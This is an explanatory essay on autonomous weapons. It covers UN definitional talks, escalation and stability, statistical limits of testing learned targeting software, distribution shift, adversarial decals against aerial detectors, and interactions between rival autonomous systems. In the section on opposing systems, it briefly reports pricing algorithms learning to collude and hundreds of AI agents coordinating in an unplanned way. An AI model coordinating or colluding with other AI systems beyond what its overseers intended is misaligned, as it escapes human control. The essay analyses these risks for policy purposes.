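# Autonomous weapons, global stability and the limits of predicting AI behaviour in war

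## What are the second-order effects of autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned simple ones for decades. Most public debate about them concerns their effects on the battlefield, such as whether they hit the right people, how many soldiers they spare, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Their second-order effects, which are more speculative, arise when governments start to plan around these weapons and their rivals respond. Wars might begin more often or grow faster, and deterrence between armed rivals might weaken, though the opposite of each is also possible. These effects could outweigh all the battlefield effects, because one additional large war would kill more people than a great deal of careful targeting could save.

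### Which weapons count as autonomous

Most of the debate starts from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, which defined a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes that the January 2023 revision defines an operator as a person, so the definition of an autonomous weapon still refers to a human.

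By this low standard, many weapons already in service are autonomous, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) accept in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*. The British Ministry of Defence set a far higher standard in 2011, when it required a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon comes close to meeting it, so the British delegation in Geneva could announce in 2016 that autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist". A fair amount of the early disagreement over whether these weapons existed was about how to define them.

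The United Nations took until 2026 to settle on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its Group of Governmental Experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25, as rendered by the Greek outlet InfoCom in *ΟΗΕ* (2026), describes such a system as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. An English draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had similar wording, covering a combination of weapons and components "that can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

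A few hours before the adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he told delegates that only a system's capability counts, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to take its intended purpose into account. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". A weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out the particular formation it goes after. It falls inside if they have named only a category and the system determines which objects in that category to hit. A missile fired at a tank column that the crew has identified would therefore be outside, but the same missile sent to look for armoured vehicles somewhere in a ten-kilometre square would be inside.

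Several delegations disliked the exception. In the debate earlier that week, which the United Nations transcribed as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate called it a loophole, arguing that the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original judgement about the target becomes. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each one.

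Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version of its report after Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes. But when In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he said that its measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text is non-binding, as Reuters noted in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the treaty talks of November 2026 ended with two more years of discussion.

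The scope of the group's work matters more here than its legal force. The group tied its work to international humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a conflict may fight. They must tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A weapon could comply with all these rules and still make another war more likely. Bangladesh's delegate raised strategic stability and Austria's raised the impact on peace and security, but humanitarian law does not provide a way to judge either.

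### From written rules to learned behaviour

Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A landmine needs no software and attacks without anyone choosing the victim, so *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists mines among the weapons with autonomous functions. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, and many learned systems in armies never select a target.

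Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, is towards the rule-based end of the spectrum, at least as its makers and users describe it in public. Operators tell the system beforehand which area to protect. It detects a launch, tracks the rocket's path and fires an interceptor only if it calculates that the rocket threatens that area. Most of this is ballistics, so an engineer can predict fairly well what the battery will do with a given trajectory. The operators can veto a shot, but they have only a split second to do so. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore treat Iron Dome as autonomous in practice, since people under such time pressure will seldom overrule the system and often could not if they tried.

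The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's transmissions, then dives into the radar and explodes. Its rule is about as simple as Iron Dome's, but human involvement ends earlier. The crew chooses where to send it and what kind of signal it should look for, and after launch nobody confirms the particular radar it attacks. The crew knows what the Harpy will do when it meets a matching signal, but may not know which radar will be switched on or what will be next to it.

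Some drones in Ukraine rely more on learned software. Commonly, a pilot flies the drone by video link and marks a vehicle on the screen. Recognition software trained on images then keeps the drone on that vehicle over the last stretch, where jamming tends to cut the link. Because a human has selected the target, a drone that can do no more than this is not an autonomous weapon under the American or UN wording. It becomes one if similar software searches an area for anything it classifies as a tank and attacks what it finds. The two kinds of drone are hard to tell apart from the outside.

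Public sources often don't establish whether a person or software chose the target of an attack. InfoCom cites press reports that Russia and Ukraine are both testing fleets of autonomous drones. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, refers to growing reports that such weapons are already in use. These accounts do not document a particular attack in which trained software chose the target, and the Turkish outlet A News cautions that public information often leaves the extent of human involvement in individual attacks unclear. Footage may not settle the question either. The South Korean gun tower Super aEgis II fires only on a human operator's command in supervised mode but can fire without one in unsupervised mode, and footage of it firing would look the same in both. This makes it harder to learn from the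 present wars how autonomous weapons affect politics, because much of the available experience comes from drones that a person controlled or may have controlled.

### A drone takes over a patrol

Suppose a government sends a platoon once a month through a valley that a neighbouring state also claims, then replaces the platoon with an autonomous armed drone. Its soldiers can no longer be ambushed there. That is a first-order effect, a direct result of using the weapon in a given fight. If the drone kills a shepherd whom its software mistook for a gunman, that is also a first-order effect. Someone with enough access to the valley could count both.

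The second-order effects of autonomous weapons come about through people's responses to them, and their direction is not obvious from reasoning alone. A minister who used to weigh the possible deaths of a dozen soldiers against each border patrol now weighs the price of a drone. She may send the drone every night, or further up the valley than she ever sent the platoon. The neighbouring country may shoot it down more readily than it would have shot at soldiers, since nobody dies, and the minister then has to decide whether to respond. If she lets it go, the border may be calmer than it was when patrols risked lives. Or the neighbour's generals may read the nightly flights as preparation for an attack and move their artillery forward.

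A weapon's direct harm is a poor guide to its second-order effects. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of a swarm that attacks uninhabited enemy infrastructure, which might hurt no one and still endanger peace. The Harpy, which attacks radars, raises a similar worry. Air forces knock out radars before sending in bombers, so a state that loses its radars has reason to expect bombers next. Tamburrini uses the term "wide consequentialism" for an assessment that considers peace and security as well as battlefield results. He and Amoroso would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems that shoot only at objects, and would restrict destabilising weapons even if they have no direct lethal effect. They concede that arguments from consequences will not support a ban on every lethal autonomous weapon, because some pose no significant threat to human welfare as a whole. They rely on rights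 and duties to justify banning those weapons.

### Stability and escalation

The vocabulary for these effects comes largely from the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals deter each other and none has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use; some authors include conventional war. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) take the United States and the Soviet Union as the standard case, since each could work out that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Stability in this sense is compatible with a lot of bloodshed. In one interpretation they offer of the war in Ukraine, Russia and the West have been doing each other serious harm because both fear nuclear escalation and expect the other to avoid it.

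Deterrence of this kind needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Missile submarines are the usual example, because they could still retaliate if an attacker destroyed every silo and airfield. Trinkunas and Lin worry that AI-assisted surveillance, together with swarms of stealthy autonomous craft and very fast munitions, could put even submarines and mobile missiles at "some additional risk". Even a small increase in risk might make a government doubt that its missiles would survive, and it may then plan to launch them on the first warning.

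Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. The Middle East had little of it in June 1967. The Egyptian and Israeli air forces were both vulnerable on the ground, so attacking first gave a large advantage. Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June and destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours. A government in that position may attack even if it prefers peace, if it believes the other side will not wait.

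Wars can also escalate without anyone wanting them to. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act, such as a malfunction. In March 2022 an Indian crew fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It killed no one, and Pakistan protested but did not shoot back. Inadvertent escalation starts when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect its opponent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. The crews carried out their orders correctly, but they did not know that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo, which its captain, by some accounts, wanted to make ready. The crisis ended without nuclear use.

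Escalation caused by autonomous weapons is hard to classify as either inadvertent or accidental, because a commander activates the weapon on purpose but no one chooses the particular attack. The escalation is inadvertent if the weapon worked as its builders intended and the opponent thought the capital had ordered the attack, and accidental if the weapon malfunctioned. With a learned system, even the owner may have trouble establishing which happened, and the opponent must respond with less information.

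The same technologies might also help stabilize a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin mention software that helps leaders distinguish real signals from noise, and precise long-range conventional weapons that give them an alternative to nuclear ones. Even so, they describe the roundtable's contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

### What the critics claim

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a weapon has a 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of setting off a war that kills 200,000 people, its expected value is 990 minus 2,000, a net loss of 1,010 lives.

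These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the chance of war. If that chance is one in 1,000 instead, the same weapon saves about 800 lives on balance. The break-even point is about one in 200. An analyst who cannot tell a chance of one in 100 from one in 1,000 therefore does not know whether the weapon would save lives on balance, however well she has measured its accuracy on the battlefield.

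The weak form of the critics' claim is that current calculations are unreliable. They argue that nobody should base a purchase or a treaty on these calculations, because the estimates of second-order effects are guesses, unlike the battlefield estimates, which have some evidence behind them, and those guesses can change whether the overall effect looks good or bad. Someone who holds this view can still expect better testing, wargames and experience to narrow the range of estimates over time.

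The strong view is that the second-order effects of autonomous weapons cannot be calculated at all. Its defenders can argue that past frequencies are a poor guide because these effects depend on the choices of opponents, who watch what a state does and adapt. There is also no record of a war between two largely autonomous forces. Learned systems can behave in unforeseen ways when conditions differ from those of their training, and an enemy will try to create such conditions. The outcomes that would contribute most to any expected total are rare and enormous. On this view, the parties face deep uncertainty, in which they cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that would produce them, or the value of the outcomes. Even an estimate as wide as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100" would then require knowledge that no one has.

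Some critics of autonomous weapons cannot consistently claim that the weapons' second-order effects are impossible to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the consequentialist case for a ban as the claim that prohibition "is expected to protect peace and security" better than permission would. Anyone who makes this case relies on at least a rough estimate of those effects.

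## Why is it hard to predict how a learned weapon will behave?

The critics' strong claim rests partly on the unpredictability of learned systems. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* gives two arguments for this unpredictability. The stronger one is that learned software interacts with a changing battlefield in ways that can surprise the owner as well as the enemy. The weaker one is that autonomous weapons are "unpredictable by design", because their makers program them to stay a step ahead of enemy systems. Being unpredictable to an enemy doesn't make a weapon unpredictable to its owner. A fighter pilot who weaves at random is hard for a gunner to predict, but her squadron still knows where she is going and what she means to attack.

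### Reliability, predictability and understandability

A system's reliability depends on how often it fails. Its predictability is whether someone can say beforehand what it will do, and its understandability is whether someone can say why. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that people usually want military AI to do what they expect, for reasons they can understand.

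A system can be unreliable and still predictable. If a weapon's software misses every tank under snow, a commander who knows about the fault can avoid using the weapon in winter. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study* (2022), which draws on a structured survey of experts, distinguishes reliability from predictability for this reason. Errors that nobody predicted are more worrying. In an example from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, soldiers who know from tests that a camera mistakes trees for civilians can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never happened in a test, they have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

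An overall error rate can also be easier to predict than any single error. An insurer knows roughly how many of 100,000 drivers will crash this year, but not which ones. An army might likewise know that its drones misidentify one vehicle in 500, and plan around that figure without knowing which vehicle it will be. This answers the critics well on first-order effects but less well on second-order effects, because hitting one bus on the wrong side of a border may matter more than a year of ordinary errors. The army also needs evidence for its figure of one in 500.

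### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large n, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A weapon that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still fail in as many as 0.3 per cent of engagements, or 30 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Few armies can afford to fire a missile that many times, so they do much of their testing in simulation or by playing recordings through the software.

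Whether 30 failures are a lot depends on how often a failure leads to war. In the invented example earlier, the weapon did more harm than good once its chance of setting off a war exceeded about one in 200. With 30 failures, it reaches that point if only one failure in 6,000 leads to war. No test range can measure that rate, because it depends on how an opponent responds.

The 3/n rule also works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Flying past the same 20 vehicles 50 times gives 1,000 trials, but they are not independent, because software that recognises a vehicle once will probably recognise it again. They may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials, which could not rule out a failure rate of about 14 per cent even if none failed.

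*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI, argues that test cases must include all the important inputs in proportion to how often they will occur. A taxi company can estimate those proportions by counting, for example, how often its cars meet cyclists, but nobody can count what a weapon will meet in a war that hasn't started.

Tests can badly underestimate a weapon's failure rate if they don't match the mix of conditions it meets in war. Suppose a weapon passes 30,000 trials against vehicles on open ground, but in the war 2 per cent of the vehicles it meets are under camouflage nets, which the testers left out. If the software fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is about 1 per cent, a hundred times the bound of 0.01 per cent calculated from the trials. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but the bound applied only to vehicles on open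 ground.

### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Learned systems are vulnerable to it because they pick up any feature that happens to distinguish one category from another in the training examples. If most of the tanks in the training photographs stand on grass, the software may rely partly on the grass to recognise a tank.

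Armed forces publish little about how well their recognition software works, so the clearest recent numbers come from mine clearance. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of detection software to find replicas of two types of landmine in low-altitude photographs from Italy. They then tested them on other Italian photographs and on photographs from the United States, where the terrain, the camera angle and the look of the mines were different. Every version did worse on the American photographs. The version that did best on the Italian ones fell from 0.908 to 0.470 on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed mines and false alarms. It found 85 per cent of the replicas in the Italian photographs and 40 per cent of those in the American ones.

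The version that did best in America dropped only from 0.880 to 0.799, so a large loss isn't inevitable. But it had not been the best in Italy, and a buyer relying on the Italian results would have chosen a version that missed most of the American mines. The size of the drop can't be used to estimate the drop for weapons, because a small mine in gravel is harder to see than a tank. Flawed tests can also exaggerate the problem. In an earlier version of the same dataset, the labels of the two mine types were swapped in the American photographs, and correcting them raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points.

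Military image collections can also lack typical battlefield views. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a set of images from public sources that covers 18 classes of military vehicle. Most are high-quality pictures with the vehicle in the middle, a view that a drone over a battlefield seldom gets. The researchers also collected frames from three videos from Ukraine and recordings from sites in France and Norway.

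It is hard for a crew to notice during a battle that its weapon's performance has slipped, because there is rarely anyone to check the weapon's answers and the software's own confidence is a poor substitute. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examined the common shortcut of averaging a radar detector's confidence in its outputs to estimate its accuracy. Under distribution shift, this tends to overstate the detector's accuracy. The paper proposes comparing the outputs with an independent reference instead, which should help where such a reference exists.

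Self-driving cars have a longer public record than learned weapons. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) sorted their 2023 crashes in California by cause. In half of the crashes, the car braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that wasn't there, and the driver behind ran into it. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people. Developers had anticipated only the causes of the remaining 17 per cent, which were missed obstacles (10 per cent) and bad plans (7 per cent).

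These figures are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often the cars crash, and a collision from behind is only indirect evidence of an imaginary obstacle. They do support Cummings's main recommendation to test military AI physically, because armies that rely on simulation alone may never discover its hidden faults. When UNIDIR released a later study by Holland Michel, he called the failures of autonomous systems "inevitable and unforeseeable". The car developers failed to foresee the two most common kinds of crash, but both became apparent after a few years on public roads. This fits the critics' weak claim, that present estimates are unreliable, better than their strong one. But armies may learn more slowly than car companies, because their weapons spend most of their time in storage and because, as Cummings notes, armies do not like to share their problems.

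### An enemy who looks for the errors

Unlike bad weather, an enemy has every reason to seek out the images that a weapon's software gets wrong. Suppose the software fails on one image in 10,000 drawn at random. If the enemy finds out which feature of that image causes the failure and can reproduce it on the roof of every truck, the failure rate in battle could approach 100 per cent, even though the test result would still be correct for random images.

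It is unclear how easy it is in practice to fool an aerial detector with a printed pattern. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that printed patterns lowered the confidence of a civilian system that detects cars from the air, though the arrangement that worked best on a computer was not the best outdoors. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) detected no effect from their printed decals in a physical test.

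The second result is less reassuring than it seems. The decals had succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time in simulation, and the physical test ruled out only success rates above 13.3 per cent, so the printed decals may have worked as well as the simulated ones or not at all. Similarly, if a weapon completed a little over 20 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 13 per cent. In both studies, the attackers also had full access to the software they were trying to fool, which an army in wartime may not have.

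People fall for tricks too. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots bombed dummy tanks that Serbian forces had built. But one pilot may see through a decoy that fools another, while copies of the same software are likely to fall for the same tricks until someone notices the flaw and retrains them.

### Opaque software and frequent updates

A neural network, the usual kind of learned software, gets its behaviour from millions of numbers adjusted in training. Unlike Iron Dome, it has no written rules for an engineer to read, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that tracing how an input leads to an output can be "functionally impossible". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small changes to an input may change the output drastically, and that typically no formal theory guarantees what the system will do.

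Knowing why a weapon behaves as it does helps a commander predict what it will do, because understanding allows people to generalise from a test. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry 40 tonnes can be confident that it will carry 30, because she understands how loads work. If a neural network has recognised a tank at noon and at dusk, she has some reason to expect that it will recognise the tank at four o'clock, but no guarantee. Without a theory of the cases in between, she has to test many more of them.

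Updates make this worse because retraining can change every number in the network, leaving the 30,000 clean trials to describe a version no longer in service. A force that retrains its software every month to keep up with new camouflage would need about 1,000 clean trials a day to keep its bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. It can easily run old recordings through each new version, and should do so to catch old faults that have returned, but the recordings will not include whatever the enemy tries next. If the force leaves the software alone, the test results still apply to it, but they become less relevant as the war changes.

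Procurement rules do not yet fully account for this unpredictability. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's core rules for buying software emphasise continuous, automated testing but are less specific about what failure rate to accept from software that behaves statistically, or how to evaluate it in changed conditions. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office covers much of this. But Cummings reports that the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing and evaluating AI.

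### The 2026 dispute over frontier models

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic quarrelled publicly over the military use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might still prove critical for national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability but the department had not accepted.

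The Pentagon's public reply was mostly about who was in charge. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). That accusation doesn't answer the claim about reliability. The department could have pointed to its own Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt.

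Amodei's statement deserves some weight, since he was admitting a limitation of his own product at the risk of losing a large customer. But he gave no failure rates, and he was describing general-purpose models, which are very different from a small program that recognises one type of radar signal. Cummings is even more critical of generative AI in weapons, though part of her evidence concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model that later models far outperform. She also notes that the vast majority of the AI now in weapons follows hand-written rules. Those weapons have also behaved in ways their owners did not expect.

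### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software uses written rules to classify what the radar detects, and in automatic mode the system can fire on its own. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A Patriot radar later locked onto an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, though nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

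A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were broad because they had to cover many different missiles, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working. The battery was not fully linked to the wider network, where someone might have corrected the error, and its crew had about a minute to decide. Like the operators of Iron Dome, they had a veto in principle, but they trusted the system.

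The US Defense Science Board later reviewed the Patriot's performance and compared these accidents with the number of opportunities for one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and some 60 Patriot units were in the area, so Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns in millions of observations is a very low failure rate. To show in advance that the rate was below one in a million, testers would have needed about three million trials without a failure.

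The Patriot's software had not learned its rules from data, so learning cannot be the only source of unexpected behaviour. But it can make a failure harder to investigate. The investigators could find the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend changes to them. If the software had been a neural network, they might have known that it misclassified the aircraft but had only a theory about why. Britain was also an ally, and it responded to the loss of two airmen with an inquiry. If the aircraft had belonged to a neighbouring country that was staying out of the war, its government might have been less patient, particularly if nobody could explain what had gone wrong.

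### Are soldiers any more predictable?

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that soldiers are unpredictable too. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, visually misidentified them as Iraqi, and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. A new weapon should be judged against people like these pilots, who were well trained and doing their best, rather than against a soldier who never makes mistakes.

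This is true, and it defeats any argument that rests only on the fact that machines fail. But showing that machines are better than people would require error rates for both in the same conditions, and neither side of the debate has produced them. Amodei contrasts autonomous weapons with the critical judgement that trained troops "exhibit every day", but gives no figures for either. Armies also have very little experience of how neural networks fail in combat, whereas they have built their training and discipline around long experience of how people fail when they are tired or afraid.

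Even if soldiers and drones had the same error rate, the drones might be more likely to make their errors all at once. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking a new type of civilian truck for a rocket launcher. On average one of them will get it wrong, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. Now suppose 100 drones run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a flaw which makes every copy misidentify the truck. The average is again one error, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no drone attacks and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do.

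Counting only the average number of victims would make the soldiers and the drones look equal, but a government whose trucks are attacked in 100 places at once will probably not assume it was an accident. This seems to me the most serious difference between human and machine error in terms of second-order effects.

 

Soldiers will also make the same mistake together if they share bad intelligence or a bad order, and the Patriot crews had all received much the same training. Shared software also has the advantage that one repair fixes every copy, which is faster than retraining 100 soldiers.

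### Limits on area, time and target

Another reply is to restrict what the weapon may do. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that a system's reliability should be judged for a particular task and a particular user, and that the result will seldom justify a verdict on a whole class of weapons. A gun that defends a ship on the open sea for 20 minutes, against objects approaching at the speed of a missile, will encounter few things its engineers did not think of. The same software in a harbour is likely to encounter more. A speaker at a 2024 Red Cross conference session likewise argued that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours (*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference*, 2024).

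Limits on a weapon's use make the conditions it meets more like those it was tested in. If a commander keeps the weapon away from places where vehicles could be under camouflage nets, the untested 2 per cent of encounters shrinks towards zero, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes meaningful again. *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), a working paper for the UN expert group, says that limits on task, time, area and environment might reduce unpredictability "to some extent", but that some will always remain.

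How much unpredictability remains depends on whether the limits on the weapon hold. Tight limits make a weapon less useful, and a commander who is losing will be tempted to loosen them. The Patriot already had a narrow job, but friendly aircraft still flew through its airspace. The owner also can't limit what the opponent sends into the area, which may include autonomous weapons that nobody has tested against the owner's.

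## What happens when opposing autonomous systems meet?

An army can test its weapons against its own targets and jammers and its best guess about the enemy, but not against the enemy's current software, which the enemy keeps secret because anyone who had it could search it for errors. When two opposing autonomous weapons first meet in a crisis, each may have passed thousands of trials without ever being tested against the other.

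Suppose both governments in the disputed valley now patrol it with autonomous drones. The first country's drone points its tracking radar at any aircraft within two kilometres to identify it. The second country's drone jams any radar that tracks it, to avoid being shot down. The first drone's software classifies jamming as the start of an attack, and the drone fires. Engineers on each side could have checked their own rules and found nothing wrong, because they hadn't seen the other side's rules. The shooting results from the order in which the two sets of rules trigger each other.

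An engineer with both sets of rules might spot the problem in an afternoon. Learned software has no written rules to compare, so the two countries would have to fly the drones against each other to find such a problem. Armies instead study wreckage, record enemy signals and build imitation opponents. This helps, but a thousand trials without a failure only put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate against opponents that behave like the imitation. Even a perfect copy would be out of date if the neighbour updated its software a week before the crisis.

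### Testing agents one at a time

There is no public record of rival countries testing their autonomous weapons against each other. The best evidence on how separately built programs interact comes from much more peaceful settings.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were designed only to earn as much as possible. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish price cuts, which nobody had programmed them to do. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

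Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also behave differently in groups than alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models at random and asked both to pick a name from a list, with a reward if they picked the same one. Each model could remember only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a shared name. Some names won more often than chance would explain, even when the individual models had shown no preference for them. Testing the models individually would not have revealed this bias. The models are now old, and they were rewarded for cooperating, as enemy weapons would not be.

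In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated in a way nobody had planned. The incident did not involve weapons.

These results support the claim that tests of single systems can miss what a group will do. They don't show that groups tend towards violence. The pricing programs in effect learned to avoid a price war, and two patrol drones that met every night for years might likewise learn to avoid each other. But the pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds together to learn this, and opposing weapons are unlikely to have that much practice together before a crisis.

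*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes conflict, in which agents have opposing goals, from miscoordination, in which they have compatible goals but fail to achieve them. If both governments in the valley want peace, a shoot-out between their drones is closer to miscoordination, although it will look like conflict to observers on the ground.

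### Predictable to the owner but not to the enemy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he argues that competition will make these encounters harder to predict. Commanders want to know what their weapons will do, but predictability becomes "an exploitable liability" once weapons fight other weapons, because an enemy who can predict a weapon can set a trap for it. He notes that developers already plan to defeat drone swarms by predicting how they will move.

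A weapon that follows a few clear rules is easy for its owner to understand, but also easy for an enemy to trap. Letting it improvise makes it harder to trap and harder for its owner to predict. Each side will also try to react faster than the other. Aguirre expects the weapons to react to each other unpredictably as a result, and too quickly for people to intervene. He expects better AI to increase this unpredictability.

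The two kinds of predictability do not always conflict, as the example of the fighter pilot who weaves at random shows. Aguirre's argument is strongest when a weapon has to respond to something the enemy has just done. A programmer may know every line of her chess program and still not know what it will play ten moves into a game, because that depends on the opponent, but she does know that it won't make an illegal move. Firm limits on where a weapon may go and what it may attack could give its owner the same kind of assurance, as long as they rule out any action that would start a war.

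It is less clear that competition will favour unpredictable weapons. Armies have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might attack their own troops, as the Patriot did in 2003. They have less reason to reject one that might misread a rival's patrol, because a mock battle shows which weapon wins but not how a foreign government would react. Aguirre argues from incentives and gives no example of an army that knowingly gave up predictability to win more fights. But the incentive seems real, and it would push armies towards less predictable weapons, as he fears.

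### How an exchange of fire grows

A simple model shows when an exchange between two weapons escalates. Suppose each side's next action is its opponent's last action multiplied by a fixed number, called its gain, which is a for the first side and b for the second. If the first side fires x shots, the second replies with bx, and the first then replies with abx. After n full rounds, the first side is firing (ab)ⁿx shots. The exchange grows if ab is greater than 1 and dies out if ab is less than 1.

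If a and b are both 1.2, each reply is 20 per cent larger than the action before it. A hundredfold rise takes 26 steps, since 1.2 to the power of 26 is about 114. That takes 13 seconds at half a second a step, or a little over two hours at five minutes a step.

If an officer needs ten minutes to understand what is happening and call it off, the slow exchange will have had two replies by then, and activity will be 1.44 times its original level. In the fast exchange, the hundredfold rise will have happened almost ten minutes before she can act. The gains were the same in both cases, so speed did not cause the growth, but it removed the time to stop it.

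Having time to intervene only helps if somebody is paying attention. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other seller's software then set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Multiplied together, these two factors come to about 1.27, so both prices rose by roughly 27 per cent a day, and the higher one passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. The first seller's undercutting did not prevent this, because the rate of growth depends only on the product of the two factors.

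Neither side in a military confrontation knows that product. An army might measure its own gain as 1.2 on a test range. The exchange will then die out only if the enemy's gain is below about 0.83. If intelligence officers think the enemy's gain is somewhere between 0.7 and 1, the product is between 0.84 and 1.2, and they can't tell whether a stray shot would die out or set off a battle.

Either side could prevent the growth by itself by responding weakly enough. An army that cut its gain from 1.2 to 0.6 would prevent it against any opponent with a gain below about 1.67. But a weapon that always returns less fire than it receives may lose the fight, and Aguirre expects armies to see such restraint as a disadvantage that an enemy could exploit.

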